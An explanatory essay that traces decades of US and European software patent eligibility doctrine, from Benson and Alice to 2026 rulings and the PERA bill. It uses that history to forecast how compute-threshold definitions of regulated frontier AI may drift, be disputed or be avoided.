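# What software patent eligibility fights predict about defining regulated frontier AI

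## Patent eligibility and frontier AI definitions: the background

Patent eligibility is the question of whether an invention is the kind of thing a patent may cover. US courts and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) have argued since the 1960s about how it applies to software, under a statute whose list of eligible subjects has not changed in that time. Frontier AI definitions identify the AI models whose developers owe special safety duties, usually by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws with such definitions, none older than 2024.

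Patent eligibility and frontier AI definitions both pose a yes-or-no question that determines whether a legal regime applies, and a lot of money depends on the answer. The patent record, with its decades of lawsuits, rule changes and redrafting, might therefore indicate how the AI definitions will fare over time.

### Claims, and who rules on them

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. The inventor applies with a written description and one or more claims, which are numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing. Zuchniarz, in *Rogue AI Patents and the USPTO’s Rejection of Alice*, quotes the judge Giles Rich on the importance of claims: "the name of the game is the claim." Someone who has written a program for planning delivery routes might claim the same program as a method, which is a list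 of steps, or as a machine, which is a computer set up to carry out those steps.

A USPTO examiner makes the first ruling on a patent application. Under *2103 Patent Examination Process*, part of the USPTO's manual for examiners, the examiner gives each claim its broadest reasonable reading, searches earlier technology (the "prior art") and checks the claim against every legal requirement. An examiner who finds a fault rejects the claim, gives reasons and, where practicable, indicates how the applicant could overcome the rejection. The applicant can usually amend the wording and resubmit, so applicants get several tries and learn something from each rejection about what the examiner will accept.

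An applicant who is still refused a patent can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the office, and then to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. Courts also rule on patents after the office has granted them, as when an owner sues a competitor in federal district court and the competitor argues that the patent is invalid. The loser can appeal to the Federal Circuit. The Supreme Court can review that court's decisions but takes very few of these cases. The office's guidance to its examiners does not bind the courts, as Zuchniarz stresses, so an examiner can follow it and grant a patent that a judge later strikes down.

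In 1963, Benson and Talbot applied for a patent on a way of programming a computer to convert numbers from one binary notation to another. *A Hybrid Subject Matter*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history of patentable subject matter, traces what happened to the application. The examiner refused it because a person could do the conversion with pen and paper, and the patent office's appeal board agreed. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the Federal Circuit's predecessor, reversed that decision, but the Supreme Court reversed the lower court in 1972.

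### Why eligibility is a separate question

Section 101 of the US Patent Act allows patents on "any new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter." Courts have added three exceptions: laws of nature, physical phenomena and abstract ideas. No court has defined "abstract idea," but since 2014 judges have applied that exception using a two-step procedure called the Alice test.

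Novelty, inventiveness and eligibility are separate requirements. A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier source already discloses every element of it. It is obvious, and so not inventive, if a person of ordinary skill in the field could have combined earlier sources to reach it and had a reason to do so. An ordinary wooden chair is eligible because it is a manufacture, and fails only because it is old. Einstein's equation relating mass and energy was new and far from obvious, but nobody could have patented it because it is a law of nature. According to the USPTO manual passage reproduced in BlueIron IP's *§2106.05 Eligibility Step 2B*, patentability over the prior art is "neither required for, nor a guarantee of" eligibility.

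The manual calls eligibility a "threshold inquiry", and part of the appeal of a threshold is that it takes little work to apply. *A Hybrid Subject Matter* cites an examiner who explained in 1968 that, once computers arrived, rejecting program claims for lack of novelty had become "entirely too involved". The office had too few trained staff and no proper files of earlier programs to search, and declaring the whole category ineligible avoided the search. The current manual warns examiners against disposing of applications on eligibility alone except in extreme cases, which suggests that examiners are still tempted to do so. Lawmakers who sort AI models by a single number are also attracted by the work it saves.

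### Why software is hard to place

A program is a list of instructions written in symbols, and a patient person could work through many programs by hand. Loading a program into a computer also makes the machine do something it did not do before. Patent law treats these two accurate descriptions very differently, because the first makes the program look like an idea and the second makes it look like a machine.

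People preferred the description that suited their commercial interests. Until 1970, IBM gave programs away with its computers. *Intangible Machines*, the preceding chapter of the same history, describes how IBM and other hardware makers argued that a program is like the paper roll in a player piano: changing the roll changes the tune but not the piano. Independent software firms, whose products competed with the free programs, replied that a general-purpose computer can do nothing until a program turns it into a payroll machine or a refinery controller. When a Supreme Court justice asked in the Benson case whether programming changes a computer, the government's lawyer answered, "It is precisely the same machine." A 1966 UK decision, cited in Kretschmer's *Software as Text and Machine* (2003), had already taken the opposite view, allowing a claim to a programmed computer as "a machine that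 has been temporarily modified".

Scientists had agreed on what most new technologies were, such as organic chemicals, before lawyers had to classify them. There was no such agreement about software, so an applicant could describe a program as whichever kind of thing the current decision-maker favoured, and the law had no neutral description to compare with the applicant's.

### Training compute, and why lawmakers count it

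Training an AI model takes an enormous number of small arithmetic steps that adjust the model's internal values to improve its predictions. Each step is a floating-point operation (FLOP), meaning an addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of these operations. It is easily confused with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled.

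*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The usual threshold in US laws and bills is 10^26 operations, which would take that chip some 530,000 weeks, or about 10,000 such chips a year at full speed. The EU AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth of the US figure.

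Lawmakers care about dangerous capability, which is linked to training compute through a chain of three correlations. Researchers who trained models of many sizes found that prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together, a pattern known as scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more potential for harm. Each correlation is weaker than the one before it. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until the skill appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, although error had been falling all along. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk".

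The reasons for using training compute anyway are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold automatically excludes universities and small firms. Capability tests require a trained model and user counts require a released one, so both come too late for a lawmaker who wants early warning. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter, and that closer evaluation should determine what precautions a developer must take.

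Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), thinks the link between compute and risk is changing too fast for them to work. She calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Thresholds certainly miss some risks. Researchers who used MegaSyn, a specialised drug-discovery model, to look for poisons got tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours, and such tools can fall far below any general threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, tried to cover part of this gap with a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Another gap is inference, the computation a finished model uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of threshold rules, finds no regime that attaches a duty to it.

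### What a classified model's developer must do

Crossing a threshold brings extra duties for the developer rather than a ban on the model. Under the EU AI Act, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The three US state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and reporting incidents to the government, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it tests for severe harms and what it will do about them.

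A threshold could also trigger audits, in which an outsider checks the developer's account, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California as trusting companies to devise their own risk practices and empowering public bodies to verify the companies' claims, which generates evidence for later policy. If that is the purpose, the state loses information as well as control when a powerful model falls below the threshold.

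### What the patent record could predict

The history of software eligibility is a single case, so it can't be used to estimate how often legal definitions erode. It can support conditional forecasts. If a cause produced an effect in patent law and also operates in AI law, the same effect is a reasonable bet there. Without a shared cause, a surface resemblance between the two fields is very weak evidence. A forecast must also be one that could turn out wrong. "The definition will cause disputes" is too vague to be much of a test, whereas "developers will release capable models trained to just under the threshold" can be checked. Four patterns in the patent record are specific enough to look for in AI law.

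Drift is a change in what a definition covers while its text stays the same. In September 1961 the Patent Office allowed an application from two Mobil Oil engineers, Prater and Wei, for a way of analysing gas mixtures. Their attorney noticed some typing errors and filed a corrected version with a little added data. The office rejected it. The statute had not changed and the invention barely had, but by then the office had started to worry about a flood of applications for computer programs.

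A numerical threshold leaves less room for that sort of reinterpretation, but it can become outdated as the technology changes. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the historical efficiency gain lower, at two to six times a year. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. At sixtyfold, that would happen in under seven months. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, which pushes more models over any fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold as capability requires less compute, and to raise it if the models it covers turn out to be harmless.

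Decision-makers can also disagree about the same text. After the Supreme Court ruled in Benson, the trade magazine *Computerworld* reported that the decision precluded patents on software, then two weeks later that it allowed them. Similar disagreements could arise in AI law. The EU Act's recitals include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in a model's total training compute, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, so two regulators could calculate different totals for the same model.

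Avoidance means lawfully arranging a claim, a model or a company so that it falls on the preferred side of a legal line. By 1966 a presidential commission was complaining that applicants drafted claims to programs as if they were claims to processes or machines. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds have the same weakness. They argue that with a given design and training method, less compute means a less capable model, so a developer who trains less to stay under the threshold also reduces the danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that developers can move spending from training to inference and reach equal capability with less training compute. The disagreement matters because avoidance can only become as widespread as it did in patent drafting if it is cheap, and rewording a patent claim costs little more than an attorney's time.

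The last pattern is that the legislature did not repair the text. A 1967 bill in Congress would have expressly excluded computer programs from patents. The Commissioner of Patents held that programs were unpatentable, but he opposed the clause because he saw no adequate way to define them. The American Chemical Society warned that the wording seemed to bar patents on any chemical process ordinarily run with automated equipment. The clause was dropped, and Section 101 has had no software provision since. For AI, the EU Act lets the European Commission move the threshold by itself, a power with no counterpart in US patent law. It remains to be seen whether the Commission will use that power in time.

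All four patterns come from the patent system, where applicants usually want their inventions to be eligible because they are paying to get patents. AI developers, by contrast, usually want to fall outside the definition of regulated frontier AI.

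## United States court decisions on software patents, 1972 to 2026

Court decisions are the best place to see how the interpretation of a legal definition drifts, because judges publish their reasons and the wording of Section 101 has not changed since 1952. Since 1972, judges have applied at least five different tests to software claims under that section. Some inventions that would probably have failed in the 1970s would have passed easily in the late 1990s and failed again after 2014.

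### The Supreme Court's tests

*Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) was the Supreme Court's first software case. Computers then often stored each decimal digit as its own group of four binary digits, so that 53 was 0101 0011. Benson and Tabbot's method converted this into the ordinary binary number, 110101, by a fixed series of shifts and additions. They claimed the method for any use on any general-purpose computer, and the Court rejected the claims. Justice William Douglas wrote that the conversion had no real practical use except on a computer, so a patent would "wholly pre-empt" the formula, leaving nobody else free to use it. He added, as a clue for other cases, that a process that uses no particular machine usually has to transform an article into a different state or thing. The Court said it was not holding that all programs were unpatentable.

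In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to allow a patent on a method of updating an alarm limit in a plant that processes hydrocarbons. An operator measures a variable such as temperature, uses a formula to calculate a new limit, and resets the alarm. Only the formula was new. Dale Flook had claimed it for this use alone, which left others free to apply it elsewhere and so avoided the objection in *Benson*. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a 6–3 majority, treated the formula as if it were already known, then looked for something inventive in the remaining steps and found only routine ones. Otherwise, he wrote, "a competent draftsman" could make almost any formula patentable by adding a conventional last step, such as applying the Pythagorean theorem to surveying.

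A rule against claiming a bare formula is fairly clear, but applicants can draft around it, so Stevens looked at what the claim contributed in substance. That approach is harder to evade, but its results are harder to predict. Lawmakers who back up a compute threshold with a general anti-avoidance rule would make the same tradeoff.

Three years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Court ruled 5–4 that a process for curing rubber was eligible. Manufacturers cure rubber in a heated press, and the right curing time depends on the temperature inside the mould, which they could not measure reliably. Diehr and Lutton's process measured it constantly, used a computer to keep recalculating the time with a well-known equation, and opened the press at the right moment. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that judges must take a claim as a whole, and that the novelty of a single step has no bearing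 on Section 101. Stevens had done nearly the opposite in *Flook*. Justices White and Powell, who had voted against Flook, now voted for Diehr. Rehnquist reasoned that Flook had claimed only a formula for computing a number, whereas Diehr's process ended in cured rubber.

The Federal Circuit went much further in *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* (1998). Signature's patent covered a data-processing system that calculated each day how to divide gains and expenses among mutual funds that pooled their money in one portfolio. Judge Giles Rich, who had helped to draft the 1952 Patent Act, held that a calculation is eligible if it produces "a useful, concrete and tangible result", such as a share price. He also rejected the idea that business methods could not be patented. The Supreme Court declined to review the case, and Rich's test remained the national rule for about ten years.

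By 2008 the Federal Circuit had changed its position. Bilski and Warsaw had claimed a way for a commodity dealer to hedge against price swings. The dealer would sell to consumers at a fixed price and make fixed-price deals with producers who faced the opposite risk, so that the risks cancelled. The Federal Circuit refused the claim and made Douglas's clue the whole test, so a process needed either a particular machine or the transformation of an article. In *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010) the Supreme Court also rejected the claim, but Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that machine-or-transformation was a useful clue but not the only test. He held that hedging was an abstract idea because it is a basic economic practice that people have long used. Four justices would have excluded business methods from patenting altogether.

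*Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) was a medical case, but it supplied the framework that judges now use for software. Patients process thiopurine drugs at different rates, which makes dosing difficult. Prometheus claimed a method in which a doctor gives the drug, measures a breakdown product in the blood, and treats a level outside a stated range as a sign to change the dose. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for a unanimous Court that the link between blood level and dose was a law of nature. He then looked for an "inventive concept" in the other steps and found only what doctors already did. This revived the approach the Court had taken in *Flook* three decades earlier.

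In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court, again unanimous, applied the Mayo framework to software in an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas. At step one, a judge decides whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the judge examines the remaining elements at step two, separately and together, for an inventive concept that makes the claim significantly more than the idea itself. Having an ordinary computer perform its ordinary functions does not supply that concept.

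### One claim under every test

Alice Corporation's patents dealt with the risk that one side of a trade pays and the other defaults. In the patented method, a third party keeps a "shadow" record of each side's account, starting from the real bank balances that morning. It checks every trade in order and blocks any that a party could not cover. If a party starts with $100 million and commits $70 million, the third party refuses another $50 million payment. At the end of the day, it instructs the banks to make the permitted payments, which are then irrevocable.

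No court ruled on this claim until 2011, so the answers below for earlier years are reconstructions. The answers for 1972 to 1981 are debatable because the claim contains no mathematics beyond adding and subtracting.

| Test | What the judge asks | The settlement claim |
|---|---|---|
| Benson, 1972 | Would the patent take over a formula? Without a particular machine, does the process transform an article? | Probably fails. It takes over no real formula, but a clerk with ledgers could do it and nothing physical changes. |
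| Flook, 1978 | If the underlying principle were already known, would the other steps be inventive? | Probably fails. Without the settlement rule, only bookkeeping is left. |
| Diehr, 1981 | Taken as a whole, is this a practical process or a bare formula? | Uncertain. The judge may not discount old steps, but there is no equivalent of the cured rubber. |
| State Street, 1998 | Is there a useful, concrete and tangible result? | Passes. A list of payments that are safe to make is as tangible as a share price. |
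| Machine-or-transformation, 2008 | Does the process need a particular machine, or transform an article? | Depends on whether an ordinary computer is a "particular" machine. Debts between banks are not articles. |
| Alice, 2014 | Is it directed to an abstract idea, and if so does it add significantly more? | Fails. Settling through a middleman is an old practice, and the computer only keeps records. |

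The patent office granted the first of Alice's patents in 1999, while the State Street test was in force. A federal trial judge held the claims ineligible in 2011. A Federal Circuit panel reversed that ruling 2–1 in 2012, and the full court set the panel's decision aside in 2013. The ten judges who sat could agree only on a one-paragraph ruling that gave no reasoning, and they split 5–5 over the claims to a computer system. The Supreme Court then ruled 9–0 against Alice. The answer changed twice between 2011 and 2013, although Congress had not amended Section 101 and the Supreme Court had changed only part of the background law.

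### The Federal Circuit after Alice

Thomas had not defined "abstract idea", so the Federal Circuit had to decide which software was still eligible. It first clearly found software claims eligible in *DDR Holdings v. Hotels.com* (2014). A visitor who clicks on an advertisement normally leaves the site for the advertiser's. DDR's system instead built a page that showed the advertiser's product but looked like the original site. The majority found the claims eligible because they solved a problem that arises only on computer networks, whereas Alice's claims had put an old practice on a computer.

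Databases usually keep separate tables for different kinds of things, such as people and documents. The database in *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016) put everything into one table, including rows that define the table's own columns. The court found the claims eligible at step one because they improved how the computer itself stored and retrieved data. Less than three months later, in *Electric Power Group v. Alstom*, the court rejected claims on monitoring a power grid. They covered collecting data from many sources, analysing it and displaying the results, but included no new method for any of these steps.

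*McRO v. Bandai* (2016) helped define which software patents are eligible. Animators used to adjust a character's mouth by eye to match recorded speech. McRO's patents replaced their judgement with rules about sequences of speech sounds, which a computer applied. The court found the claims eligible because the rules were specific and differed from how the animators had been working. Zuchniarz wants the court to generalize from this case, so that software that automates a mental task would usually be eligible if its steps differ from those a person follows.

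*Berkheimer v. HP* (2018) concerned a patent on an archive that breaks documents into pieces and stores repeated pieces only once. The Federal Circuit held that whether a claim's elements were "well-understood, routine and conventional" can be a question of fact. A judge cannot settle a genuine dispute about such a fact without a trial. A patent owner who can point to a real dispute has a better chance of getting past an early motion to dismiss, even though the Alice test has not changed.

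Mealey's *High Court Rejects Bid To Consider Federal Circuit 1st Impression AI Patent* (2025) describes *Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp.* (2025), a case about machine learning, as a question of first impression. Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* summarises the company's claims as covering event schedules and network maps that repeatedly trained models generate and update. A network map sets out which programme each local television station will show. Recentive argued that nobody had applied machine learning to these tasks before, but it did not claim to have improved the technique itself.

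Judge Timothy Dyk answered that repeatedly training a model and updating it with new data is inherent in machine learning, and that neither using machine learning in a new field nor doing a human task faster makes a claim eligible. He left room for patents on improvements to the models. *Justices Turn Down Machine Learning Patent Eligibility Case* (Davis and Weld, 2025) reports that Recentive complained to the Supreme Court that the ruling in effect barred many AI patents. The ruling does exclude a common type, in which an applicant applies a known method to a new kind of data, but Recentive's complaint overstates the opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) shows that Fox waived its right to respond and that on 8 December 2025 the Court declined to hear the case. The patent office had meanwhile been more favorable to machine-learning claims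 in its own decision, *Ex parte Desjardins*.

### Why "abstract idea" has no definition

In Alice, Thomas wrote that the Court "need not labor to delimit the precise contours" of the abstract ideas category, because the settlement claim was so close to Bilski's hedging claim. In 2016 the Federal Circuit said there was "no such single, succinct, usable definition or test", a line quoted in Managing IP's *Federal Circuit finds software claims patent eligible for fourth time this year*. Judges therefore compare each claim with claims in earlier cases to see which it resembles more.

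The best defence of deciding eligibility by precedent instead of a precise definition is in Kennedy's Bilski opinion. He argued that the machine-or-transformation test suited the inventions of the Industrial Age, but that making it the only test would put the patentability of software, advanced medical diagnostics and data compression in doubt. Congress had written Section 101 broadly to cover inventions nobody could foresee, and a definition based on today's technology would exclude some of them by accident. Another reason, from Flook, is that applicants can write around a precise definition more easily than around a list of precedents.

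Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result in Bilski, complained that the Court had never given a satisfying account of what an abstract idea is. Patent owners have since made the same complaint. The insurer USAA, which lost the $222.9 million in verdicts it had won over its mobile cheque-scanning patents, told the Supreme Court that judges had "no principled way" of deciding such cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes On USAA Bid to Save Check Deposit Patents* (2026). Realtime Data lost 211 claims on data compression in 2023. In its petition, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Another 101 Bites the Dust as High Court Denies Realtime Data Petition* (2024), it pointed out that the two Federal Circuit panels that heard its case had not agreed on what idea the claims covered.

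Realtime's loss also weakens Kennedy's defence of a flexible test. He had rejected a rigid test partly to protect data compression, but judges later used the flexible one to strike down a large group of compression patents.

Another complaint is that judges merge the two steps. Jeffrey Kohler, a software engineer who owns a patent through a company, sued Google in 2023 and lost before trial. His company's petition, US Patent No. 7,679,637 LLC (2026), reached the Supreme Court in August 2026. According to IPWatchdog's *Latest Section 101 Cert Petition Before SCOTUS Says CAFC Answered Two-Step Test* (2026), the petition argued that the Federal Circuit had used a single observation to answer both steps. If the missing detail that makes a claim abstract at step one also proves that it adds nothing at step two, the second step is redundant. Kaste's *This software engineer is taking Google to the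 U.S. Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the courts dismissed the case without examining the source code Kohler had submitted.

These complaints come from people who lost and would count for little alone, but judges and the government have said similar things. C4IP's *Congress Should Pass PERA to Fix What the Supreme Court Unintentionally Broke* (2026), a lobbying paper by a coalition that favours stronger patents, quotes Federal Circuit judges who said the framework left them "at a loss". In 2022 the US government urged the Supreme Court to take a case about a method of making driveshafts, and Zuchniarz quotes its reference to "[o]ngoing uncertainty". The Court refused that case as well. The law's flexibility let it cope with technology that nobody had in mind in 1972, but inventors often could not tell beforehand how it would treat them. An AI law that relies on a phrase such as "broadly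 capable" could leave developers with the same problem.

### The rulings of 2026

The Federal Circuit mostly ruled against software patents in 2026, often after the owner had won at trial. In February it decided *GoTV Streaming, LLC v. Netflix, Inc* (2026), in which a jury had awarded GoTV $2.5 million over software that adapts content to different wireless devices. The court compared the claims to a dress pattern that a tailor adjusts to fit the customer and found them ineligible. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court distinguished claims that use ordinary computer functions to carry out an abstract idea, which go on to step two of the eligibility test, from claims that improve how the functions work, which are eligible. GoTV's claims failed both steps because they did not specify how to achieve the result. Two weeks later the court also ruled against the owner of a machine-learning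 patent who had sued Amazon, according to Mealey's *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (2026).

Columbia University lost much more in March, when the Federal Circuit reversed a ruling that its software claim was eligible for a patent. A jury had awarded Columbia over $185 million against the maker of Norton antivirus software. The claim covered running part of a program in an emulator, which is software that imitates a computer (Federal Circuit, 2026). The system compares the program's function calls with a model built from at least two models made on different computers, then flags any call that looks abnormal. The trial judge saw an improvement in virus scanning because several computers divided the work. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Reverses Eligibility of Software Claims* says the court reversed because the technical improvements were not in the claims.

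Lawyers disagree about how much a patent claim has to spell out. National Law Review's *Here's an Abstract Idea* (2026) takes GoTV to mean that eligibility depends on what the owner claimed, and that a fuller explanation elsewhere in the patent will not help. McMichael and Tamimi's *Federal Circuit Issues Precedential Decision Reframing Patent Eligibility Analysis Under Section 101* highlights a precedential ruling that an improvement may be relevant even if the claim does not "explicitly recite" it. The two positions are compatible if a claim has to contain the features that produce an improvement but need not name the improvement. A trial judge would still have to decide case by case whether the claim contains those features.

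In April the Federal Circuit held that claims to "optimized" arrangements of signal points were abstract, which narrowed LG's loss at trial (Mealey's, *Optimization Patent Claims Abstract, Appeals Court Says, Narrowing LG Trial Loss*, 2026). In August it ruled against patents on interactive charts, agreeing with the trial judge that they claimed a desired result without the technical means of achieving it (Mealey's, *Software Company's Chart Patents Abstract, Federal Circuit Agrees On Appeal*, 2026).

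Patent owners won some cases. In June 2026, the Federal Circuit upheld two patents at step one of the *Alice* test and sent a third back to the trial court for step two (*Ollnova Technologies Ltd. v. Ecobee Technologies ULC*). In July, it revived part of a suit against Amazon over digital picture frames, partly reversing a trial judge's ruling that all four patents were ineligible (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*).

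The reported rulings of that autumn all went against the owner or applicant:

- On 21 September the court reversed a trial judge who had found claims on calculating profitability eligible (Esfandiari (2026), in *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*).
- On 25 September it upheld a judgment for Google and YouTube over internet advertising patents (Esfandiari (2026), in *CAFC Affirms Section 101 Dismissal for Google Over Internet Advertising Patents*).
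- On 16 October it upheld the dismissal of a suit over treating patients with remote devices (Esfandiari (2026), in *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Dismissal Over Method for Treating Patients*).
- On 28 October it refused an applicant without a lawyer who had claimed a computerised method of bartering groceries for silver and gold (Esfandiari (2026), in *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Rejection of Pro Se Applicant’s Bartering Method*).

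On this evidence, the Federal Circuit will usually rule against the patent. Outcomes are least predictable before appeal. Trial judges in the GoTV, Columbia, LG and profitability cases all let through claims that the appeal judges later rejected, and the parties in at least three of those cases had already paid for a trial.

### The Supreme Court's refusals and the bill in Congress

On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court refused two more petitions about the eligibility of computer-related inventions, according to *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026). In May it had refused, on the same day, petitions from USAA and from a ridesharing company that was suing Lyft. *High Court Turns Away Rideshare Company’s Bid to Revive Patents* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes the ridesharing company's complaint about inconsistent rulings. A refusal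 sets no precedent and usually comes without reasons, so it does not mean that the justices approve of the rulings below. In practice, it leaves the final decision to the Federal Circuit.

The Court was taking hardly any patent cases. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court's Patent Drought Leaves Key Debates Unresolved* (2025) counted more than 60 refused patent petitions of every kind in just under three years. The government had also stopped pressing for review. In a 2024 case, it acknowledged that it had previously asked the Court to clarify the abstract-idea exception, but argued that this case was unsuitable because the claims would fail under any reasonable reading, according to MLex's *Silence speaks volumes as IP cert denials pile up*. In a later case, the Solicitor General declined to defend the eligibility argument on which the government had won but still advised the Court not to hear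 the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Skips Case Challenging Its Patent Eligibility Test*.

The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act of 2025 (PERA), a bill in Congress, would abolish every exception that judges have added to Section 101 and replace them with a list of exclusions in the statute. The list includes mathematical formulas on their own, processes that take place solely in the human mind, and human genes as they exist in the body. It also includes processes that are "substantially" economic, financial, business, social, cultural or artistic, unless they cannot practically be performed without a machine. Judges would have to consider the claim as a whole and ignore whether any element was conventional. That would restore Diehr's approach and end the search for an inventive concept.

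Alice's settlement claim would be a hard case even under PERA. It is plainly a financial process, so it would survive only if nobody could practically carry it out without a machine. A clerk with ledgers could settle a dozen trades a day this way, but a clearing house handling many thousands would need a machine. The claim does not specify a number of trades, so a judge would have to choose what volume to assume. PERA would replace an undefined term with several narrower ones, and lawyers would then argue about "substantially" and "practically".

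The bill has support from both parties. Its sponsors include Senators Tillis, Coons, Blackburn and Hirono and Representatives Kiley and Peters, according to a letter from C4IP (2026) to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Two former directors of the patent office chair C4IP, and its board includes Kathleen O'Malley, who voted for Alice as a Federal Circuit judge in 2012. The full committee held a hearing on 14 July 2026. Several senators strongly favoured the bill, but others had reservations about its effect on healthcare costs, according to Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs*. They were mainly concerned about genes and diagnostic tests. A 2013 Supreme Court ruling had ended patents on isolated human genes, and opponents feared that the bill would bring them back. Tillis said he was willing to amend the bill, according to *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak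 PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns* (McDermott, 2026).

Section 101 covers every industry, so software companies cannot get a new definition of patent eligibility without reopening the argument over medical patents. Similarly, in 1967 chemical manufacturers objected to a clause about computer programs. A definition of frontier AI that also covers drug-discovery models or chip design tools could become equally hard to amend.

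*PERA* (Crane, 2026) still described the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act as a proposal on 19 November 2026. Versions from 2022 and 2023 lapsed without a vote in either chamber. This one will also lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the day its main sponsor, Tillis, leaves the Senate.

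## The same exclusion in Europe and the United Kingdom

US law may have drifted because Section 101 has no wording about software, so judges had to supply their own. Europe is a good test of that explanation because the European Patent Convention, signed in 1973, has a written exclusion for software whose wording has barely changed. Interpretations of the exclusion have still changed a great deal, and for almost twenty years the European Patent Office (EPO) and the UK courts disagreed about what it meant.

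Article 52(2) of the European Patent Convention lists things that do not count as inventions, including mathematical methods, business methods, presentations of information and "programs for computers". Article 52(3) limits the exclusion to patent applications that relate to those things "as such". The UK put the same exclusions into its Patents Act 1977.

Most of the difficulty came from the words "as such". On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers only a program by itself, so a claim to a computer running the program is not excluded. On a broad reading, it also covers a computer whose only new feature is the program it runs. The treaty does not settle which reading is right.

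The EPO examines applications on behalf of the member countries. Its Boards of Appeal review examiners' refusals, and an Enlarged Board rules on points of law when the boards' decisions conflict. The UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) separately grants UK patents, and applicants can appeal its refusals to the UK courts. Those courts do not have to follow EPO decisions but normally respect them.

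### How "as such" came to exclude almost nothing

The EPO started with a fairly broad reading. In *Vicom* (1986), the applicant had found a faster way to sharpen or smooth digital images, by passing a small grid of numbers over the picture several times instead of a large grid once. The board allowed the claims because the mathematics served a technical process, altering an image. It said the decisive question was what technical contribution the invention made to existing knowledge. An examiner therefore had to compare the claim with earlier technology before deciding whether it was an invention at all.

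*Pension Benefit Systems* (2000) ended that comparison. The applicant claimed a method of running employers' pension plans and a computer system programmed to do it. The board rejected the method as a business method as such, but held that the computer system was a physical thing and so an invention. It still refused the computer claim for lack of inventive step (the European term for non-obviousness), because the improvement was economic. In *Hitachi* (2004), a case about online auctions, another board extended this treatment to methods that use any technical equipment. The threshold is now so low that pen and paper would pass it, according to Tufty the Cat's *A Supreme Court Fudge* (2026), a post on a patent attorney's blog.

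Lawyers call this the "any hardware" approach. In 1986 an ordinary computer running a new business scheme would probably not have counted as an invention. By 2004 it did, though no legislature had changed the exclusion in between. Under the US Alice test, by contrast, adding an ordinary computer to an abstract idea does not make it patent-eligible.

The EPO still did not grant patents on business schemes, because it now filtered them out when assessing inventive step. The method comes from *Comvik* (2002), which concerned a patent on a SIM card with two identities. A phone user could switch between them to have work and private calls billed separately. The board held that only features contributing to the invention's technical character can support an inventive step. Separate billing is a commercial aim, so the board assumed that an engineer had been given that aim. It then asked whether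 the patented way of achieving it would have been obvious to that engineer, and found that it would.

The Enlarged Board described the result in G 1/19 (2021), a case about software that simulates how crowds of pedestrians move through a building. NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026) reproduces the main passages. The board accepted that "it has become easier to clear the eligibility hurdle" and harder to clear the inventive step hurdle. Between the two, the examiner decides which features of the claim may count towards inventiveness, and the board called this an intermediate step. A feature that looks non-technical alone, such as a formula, can count if it helps to solve a technical problem, while equipment that doesn't help to solve one does not count.

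### Why nobody corrected the drift

In October 2006 the UK Court of Appeal asked the EPO's president to refer the meaning of the exclusion to the Enlarged Board, but he declined. His successor, Alison Brimelow, referred four questions in October 2008, citing concern in the UK courts and elsewhere that some boards had read the exclusion too restrictively, according to Mondaq's *EPO President Refers Four Questions With Respect To Computer Implemented Inventions*.

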